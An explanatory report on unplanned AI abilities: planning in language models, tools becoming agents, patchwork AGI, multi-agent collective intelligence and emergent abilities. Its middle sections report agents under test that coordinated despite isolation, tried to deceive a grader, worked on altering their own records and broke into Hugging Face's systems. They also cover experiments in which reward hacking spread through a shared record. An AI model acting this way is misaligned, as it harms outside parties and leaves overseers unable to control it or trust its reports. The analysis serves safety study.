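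Theory suggests that networks with more layers could look much further ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026) describes a transformer with *k* layers that can search 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead through a set of connected points, so 5 layers give 5 steps and 10 layers give 129. The paper also proves that ordinary training can find this solution, but only with suitably chosen examples that spell out the steps of the search.

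### Do language models plan ahead?

Anthropic found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when writing rhyming couplets, even though it produces one word or fragment at a time. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger "like a starving rabbit". Signals for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had guessed that it would write most of that line without much forethought and find a rhyme at the end.

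When the researchers suppressed the signal for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also inserted signals for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the new line ended in the matching word 70% of the time. But they found signals for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some signals.

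Three studies from 2026 tested whether models that anyone can download plan rhymes ahead, and they disagree about how common this is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *What's the plan?*. They could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it by changing a model's internal values at the end of the first line. They concluded that such planning is universal, even in small models.

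In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models they tested, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, clearly used it. When they replaced the values at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The others almost never did, and kept referring back to the last word of the first line. If a model works this way, changing the values for that word may only change which word it tries to rhyme with, so some of what Maar and colleagues call planning could be a much simpler process.

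In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used a stricter test, counting something as a plan only if it caused a later word and shaped the words before it to fit. They gave five Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent the word "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Boosting the internal signals for the planned word often corrected the middle-sized models' failures. In couplets, however, even the largest model rarely planned a whole line. The researchers could steer it toward a new rhyme, but the words it wrote before the rhyme didn't make that rhyme any more likely.

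The evidence that models plan a word or two ahead is therefore stronger than the evidence that they plan a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary text prediction does little to reward planning. A model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, so the mistake does little harm to its later predictions. Training in which a model continues from its own earlier output would penalize bad plans more. Because developers train agents this way, and the leading systems are much larger than the models in these studies, those systems may well plan more.

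### Can a tool become an agent?

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that keeping a powerful AI as a tool, which answers questions or suggests plans and leaves the action to people, might be less safe than it sounds. In most software, a programmer has worked out how to solve the problem, but with a powerful search the programmer only describes what counts as a solution, and the search may find one that nobody considered. In one of Bostrom's examples, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search found a circuit that acted as a radio and picked up the signal from nearby computers.

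Bostrom also worried that a sophisticated program might first plan how to search for a solution, and that the plan could include obtaining more computers or preventing people from interrupting it. The program would then be acting as an agent, although its makers had asked only for an answer.

*Tools want to become agents* describes a simpler way this could happen. Suppose someone asks an AI for the best plan using the available resources. The AI is one of those resources, and possibly the most useful, so the best plan may be to let it act. Following that plan would turn the tool into an agent.

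Both arguments depend on which options the program can search through. A route planner compares only sequences of roads, so however fast it becomes, it will never consider buying another computer. The danger begins when a program can consider almost any action and predict the results well, which few ordinary programs can do. A language model can at least describe almost any action, so the arguments apply much better to software built on one.

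*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, gives a different reason to expect agents. A tool has to wait for a person to approve each action, so an agent is more efficient and worth more money. Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can learn how to learn, for example by choosing which data to collect. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, adds that training for effectiveness tends to produce initiative. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

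Branwen was right that developers would want agents, and they now sell many. It is less clear that agents owe most of their intelligence to being agents. Much of what a language model can do comes from predicting a fixed collection of text, and people add the loop and the tools that let it act. Branwen's argument is also mainly about what developers choose to build, and it doesn't imply that a tool will turn into an agent while nobody is working on it.

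Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks that powerful AI can remain a set of bounded services. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a service, such as translation, as having a definite task and limited time and resources. Improving the service makes it better at that task but gives it no reason to do anything else. Together, many such services could do what a general system can do. Drexler does not dismiss the dangers of agents, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him saying that the importance of these dangers is "assumed, not debated".

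Hubinger and colleagues also suggest restricting tasks to make learned search less likely. In their model, a narrow service has a small *N*, so fixed rules are often enough. Developers could probably keep services bounded, but they have good commercial reasons not to, because customers also want AI to do open-ended jobs, such as running a project for weeks, which are hard to divide into bounded tasks.

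### How broad can an unplanned ability be?

The chess network learned to look ahead, but it can only output chess moves, and nothing in its training rewarded it for knowing about anything else. The Sokoban network is just as narrow. A network can therefore learn to search without anyone programming it to, and still lack general intelligence. Language models may not have a single general planner. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "an" over "a" and for rhyming, and think that models learn planning piecemeal, starting with whatever reduces their error most.

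Newitz's example of a spam filter is a harder case, because understanding deceptive people would help the filter a little. But simple statistics about words and senders already catch most spam, and the filter only has to output yes or no. With so little error left to correct, training would do little to push the network toward learning how people think, and the network would probably be too small to learn it.

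Text prediction is different because people write about nearly everything, so almost any knowledge or skill can make the predictions slightly more accurate. That is a large part of why developers chose it. Broad ability has so far come from very large models, which companies that wanted broad ability trained on very broad data at enormous expense. A company is unlikely to spend that much on a spam filter by accident. The companies that trained the large models did not plan every skill that resulted, but they hoped for many of them.

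Ordinary software can still become much more capable than its owners realise, because they can add a model that someone else has trained. A company might use a language model to sort its mail because that is easier than training a filter. Its mail software would then contain a system that can also write code, read the staff's messages and plan, and the company may have tested it only on sorting mail.

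## Could many limited AI agents together become a general intelligence?

According to the patchwork AGI hypothesis, general intelligence might first appear in a network of AI agents that are each too limited to have it alone. For example, a company that uses a language model to sort its mail can also let the model pass work to other agents. The mail agent might use a calendar agent to find a free hour, a travel agent to book a train ticket and an accounting agent to pay for it. Together they could do a good part of an office manager's job, although each handles only a piece of it.

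### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the hypothesis in December 2025. They started from the uneven abilities of AI models, which could reason about hard problems at a doctoral level but fail at some easy ones. Different agents have different weaknesses, so a network of them might cover what any single member lacks.

They expect the market to produce many specialised agents, because the strongest models cost too much for most jobs and businesses often settle for a cheaper one that is good enough. The ordinary code that developers put around a model to set its steps and tools also encourages specialisation, because code that makes an agent better at one kind of work often makes it worse at others.

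Their example is a report on a company's finances. Agent A takes the job and divides it up. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, calculates the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. Together the agents can analyse a company's finances, which none of them can do alone.

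But this is partly because the example gives each agent only one tool. A single strong model that could search, read documents and run code could probably produce the whole report. The example therefore illustrates how agents can divide labour better than it supports the claim that general ability requires them to.

The idea owes a lot to Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Tomašev and colleagues credit. Drexler's AI services would combine into more complex ones, and some would only find and coordinate others. One service would develop new services, so the system could extend itself to tasks it could not yet do. Drexler pointed out that the most impressive human abilities already work like this, as when a company builds an airliner that no one person could build.

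Drexler's report is mostly about what people could build on purpose and keep under their guidance. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a network that nobody designs as a whole. Agents in such a network need a way to find and use one another, which the programs in Bostrom's self-assembling internet lacked. Developers have now agreed on shared protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, that give agents a standard way to connect to tools and to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues think these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains difficult, but it could grow faster than anyone can make it safe if connecting them becomes very easy.

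A network of agents could gradually become a general intelligence as agents add skills one at a time. It could also happen suddenly, if the agents together already have the necessary skills and someone introduces a new coordinating program that is much better at dividing up tasks and choosing an agent for each. Tomašev and colleagues add that a network might not need a coordinator, because agents could borrow or buy skills from one another directly.

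Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), also at Google, likewise argue in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can.

### When does a group do better than its best member?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, define collective intelligence as a group result that is better than the best member could achieve alone. If *f*ᵢ(*x*) measures how well agent *i* does on task *x*, and *g*(*x*) measures how well the group does, then the group shows collective intelligence when

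*g*(*x*) > max *f*ᵢ(*x*).

This standard is demanding because a group that simply finds its best member and uses that member's answer only matches that member. However, a patchwork AGI might not have to meet it on any particular task, because the network could be broader than any member without being better than its best member at anything. For example, if ten agents can each do a different one of ten tasks, a program that sends every task to the right agent gets all ten done, while the best single agent does one.

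A vote is the simplest way for a group to do better on a single task. Suppose that 101 agents answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 agents are, and the probability of this is

Σ (from *k* = 51 to 101) C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* agents are right. On average about 61 agents are right, and the number typically varies by about 5 either way, so it seldom falls as low as 50. Together, agents that are each wrong 40% of the time are wrong only about 2% of the time.

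The same arithmetic works against a group whose members are usually wrong. If each agent is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding more agents lowers that figure. If the other 100 agents copy the first one, the majority is right exactly as often as that agent is.

Real groups of AI agents fall somewhere between independence and copying, since many agents run the same model or learned from much the same text. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that all the agents are right or wrong together. A standard formula in statistics says that *N* such agents carry about as much information as

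*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 101 agents are worth about nine, and a majority of nine is right about 73% of the time rather than 98%. A million agents would still be worth only ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate this effective number from a small trial, so that developers can tell whether more agents would add new evidence or have already reached a ceiling.

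A search, unlike a vote, can succeed when only one agent finds the answer, as long as the others can check it. With 101 independent agents that each have a 1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰¹, or about 64%. A vote among the same agents would almost certainly fail. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses a similar distinction, taken from the psychologist Ivan Steiner, to explain why larger teams of AI agents help with some tasks and not with others.

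In practice, adding agents often doesn't help. *PACE* (2026) pools comparisons from earlier studies, including 360 between a group of agents and a single agent that could answer several times. The groups did better in only 24% of these. In one of the studies, groups did better when every agent had to stop reasoning after about 100 word fragments, too few for a single agent to finish. With 500 or more, the single agent did at least as well. Results also depended on whether the job could be split. Groups did better than single agents at looking up financial information, which agents can do side by side, and worse on software and planning tasks, in which each step depends on the one before. This supports the choice of a financial report as an example, but suggests that many other jobs would fit the hypothesis less well.

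*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) examined more than 1.5 million interactions within teams of 8 to 512 agents. As the teams grew, agents delegated more work and contradicted one another more, but they did not merge results often enough to keep up. The work also became concentrated in a few agents. When Venkatesh and Cui added a rule that forced a merge whenever a line of work had spread too far without one, the teams completed more tasks. Large teams therefore seem to fail partly because they produce more partial results than they combine.

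### Two million agents on MoltBook

All of those teams had jobs to do and an organisation that people had designed. Li and colleagues tested whether collective intelligence would appear without either. They used MoltBook, a social media site where more than two million AI agents post, comment and vote. The researchers added their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, which posted problems and then did not join the discussion.

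The test has three tiers, and each requires an ability that the tier above it depends on. The top tier used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, to see whether agents could reach answers through discussion that a single agent could not. The middle tier used school arithmetic problems with the necessary facts scattered among several agents' comments, so a solver had to read and combine them. In the lowest tier, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one.

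| Tier | Posts | Posts with no reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 2,158 | 98.4% | The discussion reached the right answer in 0.14% of threads |
| Combining information | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments gave the right answer |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments continued the count correctly |

Two of the models that most often power MoltBook's agents answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the exam questions correctly when working alone, far better than the society of two million agents did.

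The main reason is that hardly any of the two million agents took part, as if almost nobody had voted in the voting example. In the middle tier, 12 comments attempted a solution and 11 of them were right, so the agents that engaged could combine information well. But most posts got no answer, and 76.5% of the comments on the exam questions were superficial or irrelevant. Elsewhere on the site, discussions rarely went beyond a single round of replies, even under the most popular posts.

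The test provides less evidence about what happens when agents do discuss a hard question, because only 35 exam questions received any comments. Discussion produced correct answers to three of these, while the two models working alone got five and seven right, a difference that could easily be chance. Li and colleagues also removed any direct answers from the comments and gave the rest to nine models as extra material. Three then did better, five did worse and one did the same.

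Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence. That seems right, and it counts against the idea that agents would become a general intelligence just because enough of them were connected. But MoltBook's members had no reason to solve these problems, so the test can't show what they would have done if they had been given one.

### The Hugging Face incident

Less than three months later, a much smaller group of agents organised itself without anyone intending it to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices to reconstruct what had happened. The researchers published their results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,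 reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use it to retrieve hidden text as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the required way, so many agents had an impossible task. Some also had budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents later involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

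OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, one agent stuck on an impossible task found a place where other agents could read its messages, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

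Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the hidden text for any task. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent most of their later effort trying to deceive this grader. The attack on Hugging Face began mainly as a search for clues about how the grading worked. OpenAI had not used a grader that read their records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text they already had.

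On that point, the 1,200 agents all relied on the same published description of the test, so having many agents did not protect against a shared mistake.

They were much better at dividing up work. About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with a much larger budget and the same impossible task as the board's founder. The founder handed over its notes. The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Its assignments included research into altering the agents' own records, and other agents took on recruiting volunteers for experiments. During the attack, different coordinators assigned agents to separate "lanes".

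The agents also developed rules. They marked shared resources with an owner, and used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from interfering. Some created personal mailboxes. The first failed because no other agent used it, but another agent had the same idea hours later, and it spread. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 began using cryptographic signatures, which prove who wrote a message.

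Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One was learning about the grading. An agent stops running when it submits its work, so it cannot see what happens next. On the board, an agent could arrange for information to reach the others after it had stopped. A volunteer gained nothing from this and risked spoiling its own result, so recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or already expected to fail. After many unsuccessful attempts, about half a dozen agents helped one volunteer prepare, and the group learned the beginning of the command that ran the grader.

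However, the agents were often poorly organised. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and went ahead when none did. Agents also overwrote one another's work and spread confident theories about why their machines kept restarting, which later restarts disproved.

#### How it ended, and who noticed

Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined in, most of them on 11 July. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think some outside process shut these agents down, but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

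OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's own report. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI admitted that it could have acted sooner on some earlier signs.

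Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused a failure in one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company investigated and, on 6 July, moved to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. It restarted its experiments the next day. By 8 July, a new group of agents had a new message board running.

#### How reliable is the reconstruction?

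The investigators had unusually good access. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and they estimated that those agents produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it let them use its model for free for the analysis.

The investigators spent only six days on site, though, and could not run the main model themselves. Most of the records were too long for anyone to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise them. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes missed for a while. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the group was, and say they can't rule out deliberate deception. Most of the records also seem to lack a small part of the agent's activity, and some seem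 to have been cut off early. About 7% contained entries that agents had falsified as a test. OpenAI chose the period the inquiry covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The claim that no single agent could have done as much is a judgement, since nobody has given one agent the same total budget and compared the results. The main facts about the size of the group, the messages and the attack are much better supported, because they come from counts of the surviving records.

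### Why did one group organise and the other not?

Unlike the agents on MoltBook, the agents at OpenAI had a common aim. Most of them were trying to get a passing score on the same test, so a trick that worked for one would probably work for the rest. An agent on MoltBook could solve a stranger's arithmetic problem, but that ability makes little difference because the agent gains nothing from reading the problem.

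OpenAI's agents also had a lasting record that all of them could read and add to. The founder's notes were still there for its successor to use, and an agent that joined on the third day could begin with everything the others had learned instead of starting from nothing.

A record cannot be the whole explanation, though, because MoltBook has one too: its posts stay available for any agent to read. A common aim without a record would probably not have been enough either, since thousands of isolated agents working on the same test would only have repeated one another's work. A record and a common aim together explain the difference better than either alone.

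A second case fits this explanation. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki in mid-June. The agents all had the task of looking up information on the web, and they used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share techniques.

But a shared goal and a shared record are not enough, since many of the designed teams in *PACE* had both and still did no better than a single agent. The kind of problem also matters. The agents at OpenAI mostly needed discoveries that one agent could make and the others could quickly test and reuse, as in the search example. The same message board might have been much less useful if 1,200 agents had tried to write a novel together.

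Other differences could account for part of the contrast. The main model at OpenAI was newer and unusually persistent, and many of its agents ran for days with large budgets. Forlini reports that OpenAI trains its agents to communicate with one another, and that unintended communication rose sharply during training. If messages helped agents get better scores, training would have selected for sending and reading them. The agents' organisation would then be partly a by-product of training, like the unplanned abilities of single models. No experiment has yet changed these conditions one at a time in groups of this size, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

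### Cheating spreads through a shared record

A record that lets agents build on good work also lets bad behaviour spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with several tests, one of them faulty. Correct code failed the faulty test, and agents could pass it only by writing code that targeted the test itself, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

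When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a file that listed what each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In this setup, 4% of agents cheated when the file held only honest work, and 94% cheated when it held a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

Marking the cheat as rejected had a limited effect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them in the file still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and that any cheat, even a rejected one, shows agents how to pass a test that honest code can't. The agents at OpenAI had similar reasons to copy, since many faced tasks they couldn't complete honestly.

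Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and nothing was marked as accepted. Over the next few rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

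Corrections spread the same way. In teams with one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A single message from an honest agent that named the fault and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted.

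Most of the experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, and all of them used programming problems with one faulty test, so they don't show how often such behaviour starts by itself in ordinary use. But they show that testing an agent alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. A company could test every agent in a patchwork separately, find that each nearly always follows the rules, and still have a network in which most agents break the rules.

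### More capable agents can make a worse group

Better agents do not automatically make a better group either. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven small language models that competed for a resource such as charging stations for electric cars. In each round, every agent either tried to use a station or held back, knowing only how many had tried in recent rounds. If there were enough stations, the agents that had tried gained a point and the others lost one, but if too many tried, the system was overloaded and the scoring was reversed.

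Johnson compared groups of identical agents that chose at random with more sophisticated groups, whose agents used different models and learned from their results. The sophisticated groups almost never overloaded the system when there were stations for more than about half the agents, but they overloaded it more often than the simple groups when there were fewer. Agents that learn from the same history tend to make the same choices, so too many of them try to use the stations at once when there are only a few.

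Each simple agent tried with a probability that Johnson set equal to the share of agents the stations could serve. With two stations and seven agents, that probability was 2/7, so three or more agents would try at once in about 32% of rounds. The comparison is therefore partly between agents that were given a good rule and agents that had to adapt for themselves. "Intelligence" in the title means variety and learning in very small models, although Johnson cites a study in which larger commercial models did worse in the same game.

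With only one station, the most sophisticated group overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds. Some of its members benefited from the group's poor results and were on the winning side in 84% of rounds. Competing agents can lack the common aim that the agents at OpenAI had, and making each agent more capable may then only make them better rivals. This matters for a patchwork AGI because the agents in a real economy would work for different owners with conflicting interests.

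### Organisation and general intelligence

*Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) compares the incident to a theory that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky published in 1986. Minsky held that a mind consists of many small processes, each too simple to need any thought, and that intelligence results from joining them in the right ways.

Unlike Minsky's simple processes, each agent at OpenAI was a language model that could already write code, plan, and reason in words about a wide range of subjects. The agents' general ability therefore did not emerge from narrow parts in July 2026. The agents developed a way of organising themselves, including a division of labour, a shared memory and rules for working together.

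The incident also does not closely fit the patchwork hypothesis. Tomašev and colleagues describe agents with complementary skills, but about 95% of these agents were copies of one model and so shared the same gaps. The group's advantage came from searching in many places at once, keeping what it found, and letting some agents take risks for the benefit of others. This made the group more powerful than one agent, but probably did not give it a much wider range of skills.

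Organising agents can still help a great deal. Virani (2026) reports in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September and had an answer 88 hours later. People chose that goal and launched the agents. The Hugging Face incident suggests that agents can do some of the organising themselves, and may do so for an aim their developers would reject.

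There is much less evidence that narrow agents could become general together. A program that sends each task to the right specialist can let a network handle a very wide range of tasks, but only those for which it has a specialist. To handle a new kind of task, the network needs a member that can work out what is missing and build or learn it. Drexler's design includes this as the service of developing new services. An agent that could do this for almost any task would itself be close to general intelligence, so most of the network's generality would come from that one member.

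A sudden jump is therefore most likely when a much more capable model takes over coordinating a network that already has many tools and specialists. Upgrading one program could then change what thousands of others can accomplish. Something similar happened on a small scale on 9 July, when an agent with a larger budget found the message board by chance and began to hand out work.

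## Do new abilities appear suddenly?

An ability can appear suddenly during training, when a network goes from failing at a task to doing it well within a small part of the run. It can also appear suddenly between one finished model and the next, even if it grew slowly during training while nobody was testing for it. Even when an ability improves slowly, its effects on the world can be sudden. A company won't let an agent pay its bills if the agent gets one in ten wrong, but may hand over the whole job once the error rate falls to one in a thousand.

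Most research covers training runs and successive models, because they are easier to measure than effects on the world.

### The claim that abilities jump with scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues made the best-known version of the claim that abilities appear suddenly in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3's score stayed close to zero as training computation grew by several factors of ten, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

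In another test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its makers suggested that its design might be the reason. But PaLM, a later model with the same general design and about eight times as much training computation, did better than chance.

GPT-3 came out in 2020 and PaLM in 2022, so a jump that looks sudden on a graph of model size took two years. The graphs also have large gaps between model sizes. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives scores for three-digit addition of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Because the largest model is 13 times the size of the next largest, these scores can't show whether the rise between them was abrupt.

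The thresholds aren't fixed, either. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a later model with 13 billion parameters beat the largest GPT-3 on the exam questions because it learned from more text that was better filtered. An ability that first required a giant model can therefore appear later in a much smaller one, which ordinary software is more likely to use.

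The word "emergent" can confuse this question because it doesn't always mean sudden. Krakauer and his co-authors point out that in other sciences it means a system has gained a simpler, higher-level description, as when pressure and flow describe a fluid without tracking each molecule. That can happen without a jump. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that language models' abilities are emergent in a deep sense, because nobody can derive them from what single neurons do. For someone worried about an unplanned superintelligence, whether anyone could have predicted an ability is more urgent than whether it counts as emergent.

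### How a measure can create a jump

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of 20 | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | about 1% |
| 90% | 18 | about 12% |
| 95% | 19 | about 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | about 82% |

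Models that steadily get more steps right will appear to improve suddenly to someone who records only complete answers, because they go from almost always failing to usually succeeding in a short time.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this explains many of the reported jumps. They assumed that a model's error on each word fragment falls smoothly as (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and *α* is a negative one. The model then gets one fragment right with probability exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*), and *K* fragments in a row with probability

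exp(−*K*(*N*/*c*)^*α*).

When *K* is large, this stays close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rises quickly, even though nothing inside the model has changed abruptly.

They tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. The scores jumped when only a perfect answer counted, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted the wrong digits in the same answers. With more test questions, the researchers also found that even the smallest models were sometimes right. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time.

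Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. A model that gives the right option a probability of 24% and splits the rest evenly among three wrong options will answer incorrectly, but raising that 24% to 26% makes its answer correct. A small shift that affects many questions can therefore change the score a lot. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two measures, multiple-choice grading and exact matching. They also produced apparent emergent abilities in image networks, for example by counting a success only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

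Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that the error was falling in small models whose scores had not yet risen. But they thought this explanation was incomplete because it didn't show how to predict the model size at which scores would rise. Schaeffer and his co-authors claimed only that some reported emergent abilities seem to be mirages, not that language models can't have any.

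The argument is more useful for forecasting than for reassurance. If breaking into a computer takes 20 steps, an attacker who completes 19 gets nothing, so the all-or-nothing measure is the one that matters. The jump in successful attacks would be real even if the underlying skill had improved smoothly. Someone tracking the success rate per step could have predicted the jump, but only if they knew which task to watch and how to divide it into steps.

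The assumption that steps are independent also leaves out an agent's ability to check its own work. If an agent gets 90% of steps right and learns to catch and fix half of its mistakes, it will get 95% right. It will then complete 36% of 20-step tasks instead of 12%, even though its first attempt at each step is no better.

### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

Some jumps remain when researchers use a measure without a threshold. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines how language models learn to use the earlier part of a text. The researchers measured how much better a model predicts the 500th fragment of a text than the 50th, a difference that can change by any amount. In every model they studied that had more than one layer, most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training.

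Mechanisms called induction heads formed at the same time. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever came after it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. When the researchers changed the networks in a way that altered when these heads could form, the timing of the jump changed too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the ability. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads and the ability appear together.

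Narrower skills can also appear suddenly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined five sizes of the language model Pythia, with ten training runs for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came at different times in different runs, generally earlier in larger models, and some small models never showed it.

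The researchers then put the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy saved just after the leap into the copy saved just before it. The earlier copy recovered most of the missing performance. It seems to have lacked little except the ability to attend to the right parts of the text.

The longest delays appear in grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network on half of the table for division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and tested it on the other half. The network answered nearly all the training examples correctly within 1,000 training steps. It showed little sign of solving the others until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to solve almost all of them. A developer who stopped at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

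But this was close to the smallest set of examples from which the network could learn the rule. With more examples, performance on the two halves improved together. *Omnigrok* (2022) also found grokking with images, film reviews and data on molecules, though the effect was weaker and needed a somewhat unusual setup. Grokking shows that long delays are possible, but it isn't evidence that they are common in large language models.

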